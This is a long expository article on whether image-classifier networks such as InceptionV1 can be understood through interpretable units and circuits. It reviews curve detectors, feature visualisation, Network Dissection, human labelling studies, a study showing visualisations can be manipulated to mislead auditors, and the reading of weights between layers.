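# Can neural networks be understood by locating modular components? The evidence from image classifiers

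## What an image classifier computes and what would count as a modular part

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for every category on a fixed list, such as goldfish or fire engine. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute these scores through a long series of simple arithmetic operations using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly until the scores are mostly right for a large collection of labelled photographs. This produces a working network, but no written explanation of how it classifies images.

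Interpretability research tries to find out how a trained network works, and one of its older ideas is to look for parts. Suppose one part of the network responds to eyes and another to fur, and the connections show how the two combine into a detector for dog heads. A person might then understand the whole network roughly as a mechanic understands an engine. Whether trained networks can be divided into parts like these is an empirical question, and researchers have studied it longest in networks that recognise images.

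### From pixels to category scores

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A convolutional network slides filters, which are small blocks of weights, across the image. At each position, it multiplies every weight in the filter by the number underneath, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. In an example from Hacettepe University teaching slides, the image is 32 by 32 pixels and the filter is 5 pixels wide, 5 high and 3 colours deep, so each position takes 75 multiplications. The filter fits in 28 positions across and 28 down, so one pass produces a 28-by-28 grid of results.

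A further step, the ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), replaces every negative result with zero. For one filter at one position, the whole calculation is

activation = max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

where the x's are the numbers under the filter, the w's are its weights and b is the bias.

A toy example from the MIT Open Learning Library shows what this achieves. The image is a single row of ten pixels, 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0, and the filter has the weights −1, 1, −1 and no bias. Centred on the middle of the three adjacent bright pixels, the filter gives −1 + 1 − 1 = −1. Centred on the lone bright pixel further right, it gives 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. The full output is −1 0 −1 0 −2 1 −1 0, which the ReLU turns into 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0. With just three weights, the filter tests for an isolated bright pixel in the same way at every position.

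A unit, often called a "neuron" in the literature, is one such test, applied at every position in the image. Its activation is the number it outputs at one position for one image, and the unit "fires" when its activation is above zero.

A layer has many units, each with its own filter. Their output grids form a stack, and the next layer's filters slide over that stack instead of over pixels. Each filter spans the full depth of the stack, so a unit in a later layer can detect a corner by combining a vertical edge on the left with a horizontal edge below. Without the ReLU, a weighted sum of weighted sums would collapse into a single weighted sum, so twenty layers could compute no more than one layer could.

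A unit's activation at a given position depends on only part of the image, called the unit's receptive field. In the first layer, the receptive field is the size of the filter. It grows from layer to layer because each unit takes input from several units that each already cover a patch of the image. Near the end, many networks average each grid to a single number, then compute a weighted sum of these numbers as the score for each category. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

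Stanford's *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* notes describe the whole network, with all its layers, as a single function from raw pixels to class scores. Nothing in the arithmetic assigns a particular part of the network to detecting eyes. If such parts exist, they formed during training, and researchers have to find them.

### ImageNet and InceptionV1

The photographs usually come from ImageNet. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, count 14,197,122 images in the full collection. The organisers chose 1,000 categories for the yearly contest, with 1,281,167 images for training and 50,000 for validation. They gathered the photographs from Flickr and search engines and paid online workers to check them. A manual review of 1,500 test images found 5 wrong labels.

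Each ImageNet photograph has one label, which names a whole object. The labels don't identify parts such as eyes, but the choice of categories still affects which parts a network learns to detect. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, and the list now includes 120 breeds. Telling a whippet from a greyhound takes fine detail, so it is unsurprising that networks trained on ImageNet contain many units for snouts, ears and fur.

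InceptionV1 is the network that researchers have studied most closely by hand. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it under the name GoogLeNet as Google's winning entry to the 2014 contest. The contest measured top-5 error, the share of images whose correct category is missing from the five highest-scoring guesses. Averaging the predictions of seven trained versions over 144 crops of each image gave an error of 6.67%. One network with one crop had an error of 10.07%, which is the fairer figure for interpretability studies, since they normally examine a single network.

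The network is 22 layers deep and has roughly 6.8 million weights, based on the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list. It starts with three ordinary convolutions, followed by nine larger blocks named mixed3a to mixed5b. Each block runs filters of width 1, 3 and 5 side by side, along with a pooling path (pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood), and stacks the results. The stacked output has 256 units in mixed3a and 480 in mixed3b. Szegedy and colleagues call these blocks "Inception modules", an unfortunate name here because it refers to a repeated design whose units need not share a function.

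The filter sizes and step lengths also determine how much of the picture can affect a unit (its receptive field). The input is 224 by 224 pixels. The largest receptive fields are 59 by 59 in mixed3a and 91 by 91 in mixed3b, and by mixed4b they are larger than the picture. An eye therefore fits within the receptive field of an early unit, but a unit that detects a whole dog filling the picture has to be deeper in the network.

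InceptionV1 is long out of date as a classifier. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, gives a winning error of 2.25% for 2017. Researchers still study InceptionV1 partly because it is small and partly because so much is already known about it. The online journal Distill, which published a long series of articles on the network, put it at around 10,000 units, few enough for a group to go through one by one. Gorton (2024) and *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) both returned to it with newer tools.

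Many later classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and pass information between them through attention. The image determines how much each patch draws on every other patch. Opposite corners of a picture can affect each other in the first layer, whereas in a convolutional network that takes many layers.

### The claims of 2020

The best-known case for reading a network part by part is an essay by a group then at OpenAI. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims:

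1. Features are the basic parts of a network. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as an edge at a certain angle or a floppy ear. It corresponds to a direction, which means a weighted combination of the units in one layer. Often a single unit is enough.
2. Weights join features into circuits. A circuit is a set of features together with the weighted connections between them, often with fewer than a dozen features in it, and a person can study it closely enough to read off the method of computation.
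3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. Olah and colleagues call this universality.

Olah and colleagues also called their claims "deliberately speculative". They modelled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of those are still accepted in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues described their own evidence for universality as anecdotal, and thought that research on circuits could survive if universality proved false. They also meant the claims partly as advice on how to study networks, which could be useful even if the claims are true of only some networks or layers.

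Olah and colleagues drew what confidence they had from thousands of hours studying individual units, mostly in InceptionV1, where they could trace how the network combines eyes, snout, fur and tongue into a dog head. But they also found polysemantic units, which respond to several things with no apparent common theme. One in mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They suspected that such units result from superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units.

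Other researchers doubted the basic claim about features. *Curve detectors*, a follow-up article on units that respond to curved lines, describes disagreement in the field over whether networks represent "articulable properties of images" at all. For example, a unit that fires at eyes might be responding to a texture that tends to surround them in ordinary photographs. Olah and colleagues conceded that people often lack the words to distinguish a detector for an object from a detector for a texture that correlates with the object.

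### Units, circuits and modules

There is a further ambiguity in the phrase "modular component", which can refer to a unit, a circuit or a module.

A unit tracks a feature when its activation is a good guide to whether the feature is present. A circuit computes the feature when earlier features and the weights connecting them to the unit account for that activation. To count as a module, a group of units must also do one identifiable job and depend little on the rest of the network, so that a researcher could remove it or switch it off without much disturbance elsewhere. *Zoom In* makes claims about features and circuits but does not claim that a network divides into modules, although readers may infer this from talk of "parts".

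Take an eye detector in mixed3b, and grant that it fires at eyes and at almost nothing else. Is it a module?

An eye detector depends on earlier detectors for edges, small curves and circles, and a detector for wheels or buttons depends on many of the same ones. Removing everything the eye detector depends on would therefore damage much else in the network. Its output is also available to many units. In the design that Szegedy and colleagues describe, 368 filters in the next block take the output of mixed3b directly as input, and each has a weight for every one of the 480 units. The design doesn't ensure that the eye detector affects only the units that detect faces. If it does, that is because training happened to push its other weights close to zero.

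The network also detects eyes in more than one place. The appendix to *Feature Visualization*, a picture catalogue of InceptionV1's units, shows dog-eye units in mixed4a too. So the detector in mixed3b could track eyes perfectly and still share its inputs with other units, send its output to many of them, and duplicate information they carry. The network's final answer might not even depend on it.

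A module can also contain no readable units. Twenty units might together process the texture of water, with almost no connection to the rest of the network, while none of them individually responds to anything a person could name.

Olah and colleagues thought that, with enough effort, statements about a whole model's behaviour might break down into statements about its circuits. This is plausible if circuits interact weakly. But if every circuit is connected to many others through thousands of small weights, a correct account of each circuit could still leave the behaviour of the whole model unexplained. Even for the curve detectors, which they knew very well, they reported many small weights whose role they did not understand.

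### Tests that a part could pass

Researchers can put a candidate part to several tests, and a pass on one of them implies surprisingly little about the others.

| Test | What a pass means for the eye detector | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | It fires much more strongly for eyes than for anything else | Whether later layers make any use of it |
| Readable construction | The weights leading into it show how earlier features combine into an eye | Whether the many small weights add up to something else |
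| Effect when removed | Setting it to zero harms the scores where eyes matter and changes little otherwise | How the unit computes its activation |
| Separability | It still works with most of its links to the rest cut, and the rest still does its other jobs | Whether the job is one that a person can describe |
| Recurrence | Other networks, trained from different random weights, contain one too | Whether it is important in any of them |

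Each kind of evidence bears on only some of these. Recording which images make a unit fire gives evidence about selectivity. Reading weights gives evidence about construction, which can be checked strictly, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will change. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of learned features. Those features can be put through the same tests when single units are too mixed to interpret. Removal experiments measure effects. Extracting the connections that serve one category also partly tests separability, since the extracted part has to run without the rest, and dividing a whole network into groups of units tests it directly. Testing for recurrence requires comparing at least two networks.

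*Zoom In* (Olah et al.) lists seven kinds of evidence for a detector, from images that make the unit fire to a hand-written copy of its weights. All seven concern either which inputs the unit responds to or the weights around it. None involves removing the unit or testing whether it can work apart from the rest of the network, so an eye detector could meet all seven without being a module.

If a researcher sets the eye detector to zero and the scores barely change, the unit may still detect eyes as well as it seemed to, because other units may carry the same information.

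## Evidence from what makes single units fire

Researchers test whether a unit detects eyes by examining its activations. Anyone with a copy of the network can record these by running a photograph through it, but interpreting them is harder. A photograph of a dog contains not only eyes but also fur, a nose, a lawn and perhaps a blurred fence, and researchers can't tell from a high activation alone which of these caused it.

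### Four ways to find out what a unit detects

The simplest method is to run the network on a large set of photographs and look at the ones that make the unit fire most strongly. If the top hundred all show eyes, the unit probably has something to do with eyes. But things that occur together in the world also occur together in these photographs. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of the curve detectors in mixed3b show clocks, and someone who saw only those might call it a clock detector.

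Feature visualisation avoids the problem by building an image from nothing, so that everything in it is there because it made the unit fire more. The procedure in *Feature Visualization* runs as follows:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and add up the unit's activation over all positions.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives, for every number in the image, how much a slight increase would raise that total.
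4. Change the whole image slightly in the direction that raises the total.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for 2,560 rounds in the case of the published pictures.

On its own, this procedure tends to produce fine-grained patterns that excite the unit but resemble nothing in a photograph. The remedy is to alter the image at random before each step, by shifting it up to 16 pixels, rescaling it by up to 5%, rotating it by up to 5 degrees and shifting it again by up to 8 pixels. These changes disrupt patterns that depend on exact pixel alignment, but an eye remains recognizable after a small shift.

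One image may also show only one of several things that excite the unit. A researcher can therefore optimise several images together and add a "diversity term" that lowers the score the more alike their Gram matrices are. For units i and j in a layer, the matrix entry is the product of their activations, summed over all positions, so the matrix shows which units tend to fire together in an image.

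Adding a diversity term, which pushes the visualisations to differ from one another, changed the interpretation of unit 143 in mixed4a. The simple visualisation has eyes and downward curves, which suggests the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one had upward curves, leaving mostly fur texture. The photographs also suggested that the unit responds to fur texture, since one that excited it showed a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur. But the diversity term can introduce unrelated details, including eyes.

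Researchers can also draw the test images themselves, which lets them vary one property, such as the angle of a line, while holding everything else fixed. A graph of a unit's activation against that property is called a tuning curve. The tool comes from visual neuroscience, where experimenters have long recorded how a cell in an animal's brain responds as a pattern rotates. Drawing works better for curves and corners than for dogs, although Olah and colleagues proposed rendering a three-dimensional model of a dog's head from many angles.

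All three methods need a person to look at the results. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the judgement by comparing activations with images that people had already labelled. Their collection, called Broden, has labels for 584 kinds of object, 234 parts, 47 textures and 11 colours, along with scenes and materials, and most labels come with an outline that is exact to the pixel. For each unit k, the method finds a threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. It enlarges the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and marks the region above the threshold. It then compares this region, M, with the region L that people labelled as concept c:

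IoU(k, c) = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The numerator is the number of pixels in both regions, and the denominator is the number in either, each summed over the images. The unit counts as a detector for the concept if this ratio, the "intersection over union", is above 0.04.

That threshold is lenient. Suppose a unit marks 100,000 pixels across the collection and labelled eyes also cover 100,000. An overlap of about 7,700 pixels gives a score of 0.04, so the unit could count as an eye detector even though more than 90% of the pixels it marks lie outside any labelled eye. Some leniency is reasonable because a coarse grid can't trace a sharp outline, and Bau and colleagues report that moving the threshold changes how many detectors they find but not how the networks rank. They also asked people whether the labels fitted the image patches that activated each unit most strongly. In the last convolutional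 layer of AlexNet, an older classifier that they had trained on scenes, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for units that people could interpret at all, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns.

The same paper tests whether single units are worth singling out. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of that last layer with 256 random mixtures of them (mathematically, a rotation). A later layer can undo a rotation exactly, so the network loses no information and can classify just as well. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If the random mixtures had been just as interpretable, calling the units "parts" would have been an arbitrary choice. *Feature Visualization* supports a milder version of this result, reporting that random directions often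 look interpretable too, but less often than units do.

### The curve detectors

The ten curve detectors in mixed3b are the most thoroughly studied group of units in InceptionV1. The OpenAI group chose them because curves are only slightly more complex than edges, which almost everyone agrees networks detect, and because curves are easy to draw. The group expected to study them for a week but took months.

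"Curve Detectors" aims to show that curves cause the units to fire, that many kinds of curve do so, that nothing else does, and that the family of units covers every orientation. Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even with a diversity term that rewarded differences between the images. Most of the other tests focused on a single unit, 3b:379 (unit 379 in layer 3b).

This unit fires in only 11% of cases, and its average value before the ReLU is about −200. When it does fire, it mostly fires weakly, and stronger activations are exponentially rarer. The photographs that activate it most contain curves that match its visualisation. Weaker activations occur with curves that are too flat or slightly rotated. Values around zero occur with straight lines, and the most negative values occur with curves that face more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

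To check this impression, one of the researchers drew over 800 images, with equal numbers from each band of activation. Without seeing the activations, he labelled each image by hand as a curve, an imperfect curve, no curve, or a curve facing the wrong way. The labels separated cleanly by activation, and the images labelled as curves had the highest activations.

However, strong activations are so rare that most of the images he would have labelled as curves fall where the unit fires weakly or not at all. A sceptic could argue that the unit is a curve detector in only a small part of its behaviour. The group responded by weighting each activation by its size as well as its frequency, which gives its contribution to the unit's average output, or expected value. An activation of 500 that occurs once in a thousand positions contributes as much as an activation of 5 that occurs once in ten. Curves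 and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's average output.

The 55% figure is a majority, and strong activations may matter more than the measure reflects, because a pooling step passes on only the largest value in each neighbourhood. The group attributed the remaining 45% to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. They had some evidence for this. When they traced which earlier units had excited 3b:379 in the apparently curveless images, many of those images turned out to contain faint curves, and the labeller had begun to see afterimages after hundreds of curves in a row. Still, they went back to the images knowing what they hoped to find, and nobody repeated the blind labelling afterwards with the faint curves pointed out. The evidence is much better for the unit's strong activations than for its weak ones.

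When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one curve detector, its activation fell smoothly as the curve turned away from the detector's preferred angle in either direction, and the next detector in the family began to fire. Together, the ten detectors cover the full circle of orientations. Their coverage is sparse in places near the top, where "double curve" units, which respond to two orientations, help fill the gaps.

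Drawn curves produced the strongest responses, up to 24 standard deviations above the unit's average on photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Tight curves excited the unit over a wider range of angles than gentle ones, which makes sense because a tight curve contains more orientations. The researchers also tested sharp angles, to check whether the unit responded to anything with an edge in the right place. Angles excited it when one side lay along the line of the preferred curve, but less than curves did, and the activation rose steadily as the researchers rounded off the corner.

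In these drawings, barely visible changes to the angle or curvature also moved the activation by several standard deviations. So "fires for curves" is true on average, but the unit can respond very differently to two drawings that look the same. The group found similar fragility as early as the network's second layer, so it isn't specific to curves.

Another unexplained finding is that the curve detectors also respond to short lines that stick out at right angles from the curve, like the teeth of a comb. This may help with wheel spokes and the marks on a clock face, or it may be a by-product of how the network builds the units. The group suggested several explanations but did not favour any of them.

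Olah and colleagues claimed only that other causes of firing must be rare or weak, and the results support that claim. These results are about the best evidence available for any unit in the network, and they come from an early layer and involve a feature that people can draw.

### The first 1,056 units, and the rest

Months of work on ten units would be weak support for a claim about ten thousand, so the OpenAI group also made a broader and much quicker survey of the five layers from the first convolution to mixed3b, which have 1,056 units in total. They sorted the units into families by looking at visualisations, photographs and connections. They studied some units in detail but spent only a few minutes on many of them.

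The units in the survey become roughly more complex from layer to layer. The first layer consists mostly of edge filters and units that compare one colour with another. The second has edge units that tolerate small changes in position. In the third, about a quarter of the units respond to lines. This layer also has tiny curve and corner detectors and one detector for very small circles. Mixed3a has units that respond to triangles and to the absence of colour, as well as various small-circle and eye detectors. Mixed3b has units for object boundaries, fur that parts in a particular direction, and spirals, along with crude detectors for very small heads.

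The survey sensibly groups small circles and eyes together at mixed3a, because an eye that fits inside a receptive field of 59 pixels may be little more than a dark circle with something around it. Calling such a unit an eye detector is partly a choice of words. The same applies to unit 406 in mixed4a, one layer past those the survey covers. Photographs show that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from the side, but without them it looks like a confusing curve detector with a second preference at odd angles.

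Some units respond to patterns that no one would have thought to look for. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. Broden has no label for this pattern, and automatic matching did poorly on these layers in general. For units that looked like curve or boundary detectors, it often returned a weak match to a whole object. Its best match for unit 372 in mixed3b was "cat", though the unit seems to respond to whiskers that point left.

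The group said it thought some of its families were real and others only convenient. Many units in mixed3b had no simple description. Some seemed to be an early step toward detecting an animal's body part, but they also fired for many other things.

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), Olah estimated that about 3,000 of about 10,000 units were understood "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision. If both figures use the same standard, early vision accounts for some 850 of the 3,000, and Olah's group understood only about a quarter of the roughly 9,000 units in deeper layers. Those layers contain the units for dog heads and car wheels, which are where the idea of recognisable parts is most appealing. The group was judging its own understanding, and part of the shortfall comes from units that respond to several unrelated things.

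### Texture or object

Olah used unit 409 in mixed4b to show how a label can go wrong. The photographs that activate it show dogs' heads, so it could be a dog-head detector. But it could also be a snout detector with a large receptive field, or a detector for a kind of fur that grows only on heads, since either would respond to much the same photographs. The visualisation combined a snout, eyes and fur in one arrangement, which favours the dog-head explanation. Unit 143 first seemed to detect the top of a dog's head, but further visualisations favoured fur. Visualisation can therefore support or undermine an initial label, and each unit has to be checked separately.

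Many researchers came to suspect that these units detect texture because of evidence about whole classifiers. In an experiment led by Robert Geirhos, images combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People usually identified the object by its outline, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually went by the surface. If the whole classifier relies on texture, an apparent ear or eye detector is probably a texture detector too.

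Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, think the experiment was biased. Its "texture" still contained pieces of outline and colour. It also covered both the object and the background, so the texture category occupied more of the picture. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons. Burgert and colleagues instead took ordinary photographs from 16 categories, weakened one kind of information at a time, and measured how much accuracy remained.

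The experiment weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces and keeps edges. It weakened shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid broke up the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid broke up local shapes too. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, kept 80% of its accuracy with texture weakened and 83% under the coarse shuffle, but only 28% under the fine one. Twenty human participants kept 76% under the fine shuffle. Newer training methods raised ResNet-50's figure to 62%.

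The comparison is slightly uneven. The researchers found that a nearly identical setting of the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the fine shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that relied heavily on texture might still do well with half of it. Stronger smoothing would give stronger evidence, but it also damages shape, which is presumably why they avoided it.

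In an image 224 pixels wide, the coarse shuffle's pieces are about 75 pixels across and the fine shuffle's about 37. The older ResNet-50 evidently relied on shapes that mostly survive in the larger pieces but not in the smaller ones. Faces and wheels are about that size in many photographs, so the result fits a network full of part detectors better than one that responds only to surfaces. However, the result concerns the accuracy of a whole network, and that network is not InceptionV1. It removes one reason to distrust eye detectors in general, but it doesn't show that any particular unit detects eyes.

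### When visualisations mislead

Those arguments relied heavily on feature visualisation, which is supposed to separate what causes a unit to fire from what merely correlates with its firing. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tried to make the method fail in *Don't trust your eyes*.

They built a "fooling circuit" inside InceptionV1. It starts from a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and adds a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. This classifier has an easy job, because a visualisation starts as noise and never looks much like a photograph. With k as some very large number, the new unit A computes, in outline,

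A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

For a photograph, E is 1, the doughnut term drops to zero and A behaves like F. During feature visualisation, E is 0, the feather term drops to zero and A behaves like D. A therefore responds to feathers in every photograph, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. With a small change to the design, the visualisation showed the Mona Lisa. When Geirhos and colleagues did this to the whole last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In ResNet-50 they used a different method, which relies on visualisations causing far larger activations than photographs. It gave all 512 units of one layer nearly the same picture with no loss of accuracy.

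Geirhos and colleagues accept that sabotage is unusual, though it matters for an outside auditor, and nobody had tampered with InceptionV1, the network in which the OpenAI group found its curve detectors. So they also tested the untouched InceptionV1. They made visualisations for the units of the last layer, where each unit's category is known, and fed them back into the network. If a "cat" visualisation captures how the network recognises cats, it should excite roughly the same earlier units as cat photographs do. They measured this similarity layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. The score was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

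This is serious evidence about pictures of whole categories, but weaker evidence about the curve detectors. An image passes through the entire network before it reaches the last layer, which leaves many ways to get a high score there, whereas mixed3b is only a few layers from the pixels. That difference doesn't show that the early pictures are sound, but the experiment didn't test them.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on the accuracy that can be guaranteed when predicting a unit's activation from the images that excite it most and least. Someone who knows both images and their activations can guess the midpoint of the two activations for any new image and be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no other way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because for any unit there is another possible unit with the same two extreme images and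 very different activations for other images. They recommended using visualisations to explore rather than to confirm, and combining them with photographs.

The theorem is about the worst case, and trained units may be far from it. But it shows which evidence matters. The good evidence for 3b:379 comes from photographs across its whole range of activations and from hundreds of drawings, and the argument would hold without the visualisation. Most of the units in the quick survey have no such evidence.

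### Tests with people

Another way to test whether units are understandable is to ask people with no stake in the answer. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks. A participant saw nine images that strongly excite a unit and nine that barely do, then had to choose which of two new photographs excites it more. Guessing would be right half the time.

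People were right about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs, and this varied little between networks. None of the newer or larger models did better than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and the most recent designs did slightly worse. Feature visualisations helped less than photographs for every model where the researchers tried both.

These scores come from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by drawing the photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with visualisations it was close to chance. The units that people understood in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood in the harder version. An image at the 99th percentile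 still activates the unit more than almost any other image does, so people had learned from the examples only what produces the unit's very strongest activations.

Even the scores on the easy task were somewhat inflated. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task but replaced the strongly exciting examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People's scores should have dropped to 50%, but they were 60% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently because people worked out what the unit does not respond to and eliminated that option. ResNet-50 had the higher score in the 2023 study, 83% to 80%, but the transformer's score is further above its baseline.

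Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that people cannot solve by eliminating a wrong answer. In one, people see the examples and click where they think the feature is in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. The researchers used both tasks with 377 participants to test features from sparse autoencoders, instead of single units, in six vision transformers. Two of the models had learned from category labels. The other four were "foundation models", which learn from images alone or from images with text and are then used as a starting point for many tasks.

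| Model | What it learned from | Clicking score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Category labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Category labels | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

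ViT-B is the same size as the four foundation models, which makes it the fair comparison, and it beats them all on both tasks. A model's performance at other tasks did not predict its score. Features that fire in one compact place were easier to understand than features that fire all over the image, which may explain why DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did better than DINOv2. The last column shows that people felt most confident about DINOv2, even though they were worst at locating its features.

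Bau and colleagues had found the opposite trend in 2017, with more concept detectors in ResNet than in GoogLeNet, and more in GoogLeNet than in AlexNet. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Network Dissection counts how many different concepts have a detector somewhere in a layer, whereas the human tests measure how well people understand a typical unit. Bau and colleagues showed that tripling the number of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer raises the Network Dissection count a lot. A larger network could have more units that people understand and also more that they don't.

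### Automatic labels and how far to trust them

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that tests with people would cost about $25,000 for GoogLeNet alone, so much of the recent work tries to have other AI models write the labels. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes the progression from Network Dissection, which uses a fixed list of concepts, to methods that use CLIP to match a unit's images with any text, and methods that have a language model write a full description. For units that respond to more than one thing, some methods allow compound labels such as "cat OR dog", or weighted ones such as three parts dog to two parts cat. *LINE* (2026) introduces a system that refines its label over several rounds using a language model and an image generator. Its stated weaknesses include that the search may follow only one meaning of a unit that has several, and that image generators are poor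 in fields such as medical imaging.

Most of these methods start from the photographs that excite a unit most, so they have the old problem of confusing what the unit detects with things that often appear alongside it. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gives the example of a spiderweb unit that gets labelled "spider" because the two usually appear together. It proposes also showing the labelling model similar images that do not excite the unit, such as a spider without a web, so that the difference stands out.

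A label also needs a test. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes one that uses synthetic pictures. An image generator produces examples of the labelled concept, and the score places the unit's average activation on them, a(k), on a scale set by its averages for all the other candidate labels t:

score = (a(k) − minₜ a(t)) / (maxₜ a(t) − minₜ a(t))

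This is better than judging a label by the photographs that suggested it, but the formula always gives the best label on the list a score of 1, even if none of the labels fits the unit. And if the generator tends to put spiders in webs, "spider" will again score well for the spiderweb unit.

The problem extends to commonly used metrics. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts many of them into a common mathematical form and tests whether their scores change after massive changes to the concept labels. For many common metrics, the scores stayed the same. Such a metric can't distinguish a good description of a unit from a bad one, so a high average score for thousands of automatic labels means little until the metric has passed this test.

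## Evidence from the weights between units

People and language models both label a unit based on which images make it fire. The weights leading into the unit are a separate source of evidence. Together with the bias, they determine how the unit responds to any input from the previous layer, including inputs produced by images nobody has tested. If a reader can see in those weights how earlier features combine to detect an eye, the label depends much less on which photographs were in the collection.

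Researchers have long published pictures of first-layer weights, which attach directly to the red, green and blue values of the pixels and so look like tiny images. Deeper weights got far less attention. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Visualizing Weights* that, to their knowledge, the OpenAI group was the first to find meaningful algorithms in the weights between hidden layers, the layers between the pixels and the final scores.

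### Reading one connection

In a convolutional network, a small grid of weights connects an earlier unit to a later one. A 5×5 filter has 25 weights for each earlier unit, one for each position relative to the centre. If the top-left weight is positive, the later unit's activation rises when the earlier unit fires up and to the left of the centre, and researchers say the earlier unit excites the later one there. If the weight is negative, the activation falls, and the earlier unit inhibits the later one.

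The grid of weights is hard to interpret without knowing what the units at both ends detect. Voss and colleagues compare the task to reverse engineering a compiled program, where an analyst has to name the stored values before the instructions make sense. They use feature visualisations as the names, which seems to bring back all the problems with visualisations. Olah answered a similar worry in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* by saying that the pictures only name the units, while the weights define them. Anyone who doubts a name can check how the previous layer produces that unit's activation, and continue back to the pixels. This is feasible for a unit four or five layers deep, but it takes an enormous amount of work for one near the end of the network.

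InceptionV1 adds a complication. To save arithmetic, its blocks put a narrow layer in front of the wider filters. By the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list, the 5-by-5 filters in mixed3b take their input from just 32 narrow-layer units, each of which mixes all 256 units of mixed3a at a single position. With so much passing through so few units, many of them are polysemantic and hard to name. The OpenAI group therefore skips over them by multiplying the two sets of weights:

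W(i → k, p) = Σⱼ A(i → j) · B(j → k, p)

Here i is a unit in mixed3a, k is a unit in mixed3b, p is a relative position, and the sum runs over the narrow-layer units j. A holds the weights into the narrow layer and B the weights out of it. The result is a 5-by-5 grid of weights for each pair of units i and k, as if the narrow layer weren't there.

However, multiplying the weights leaves out the narrow layer's own ReLU. Suppose unit P feeds a narrow-layer unit with weight 1, unit Q feeds it with weight −1, and the narrow-layer unit feeds a later unit with weight 1. Multiplying gives Q a weight of −1, which would suggest that Q inhibits the later unit, but it does so only when P is also firing. When Q fires alone, the narrow-layer unit's value is negative, the ReLU turns it into zero, and Q has no effect.

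The same multiplication can cover several full layers, which sometimes makes the weights easier to interpret. Unit 208 in mixed3b draws most strongly on five units that compare black and white with colour. Multiplying the weights back one more layer shows that these five units together detect an absence of colour in the centre.

At other times, multiplying the weights hides the mechanism. Boundary detectors respond to fine detail on one side of an edge and smoothness on the other, whichever side each is on. A unit two layers back that detects fine detail therefore excites a boundary detector by one route and inhibits it by another. These effects cancel in the multiplied weights, so the unit seems to have almost no influence even though the connection is strong. Voss and colleagues show this for unit 345 in mixed3b.

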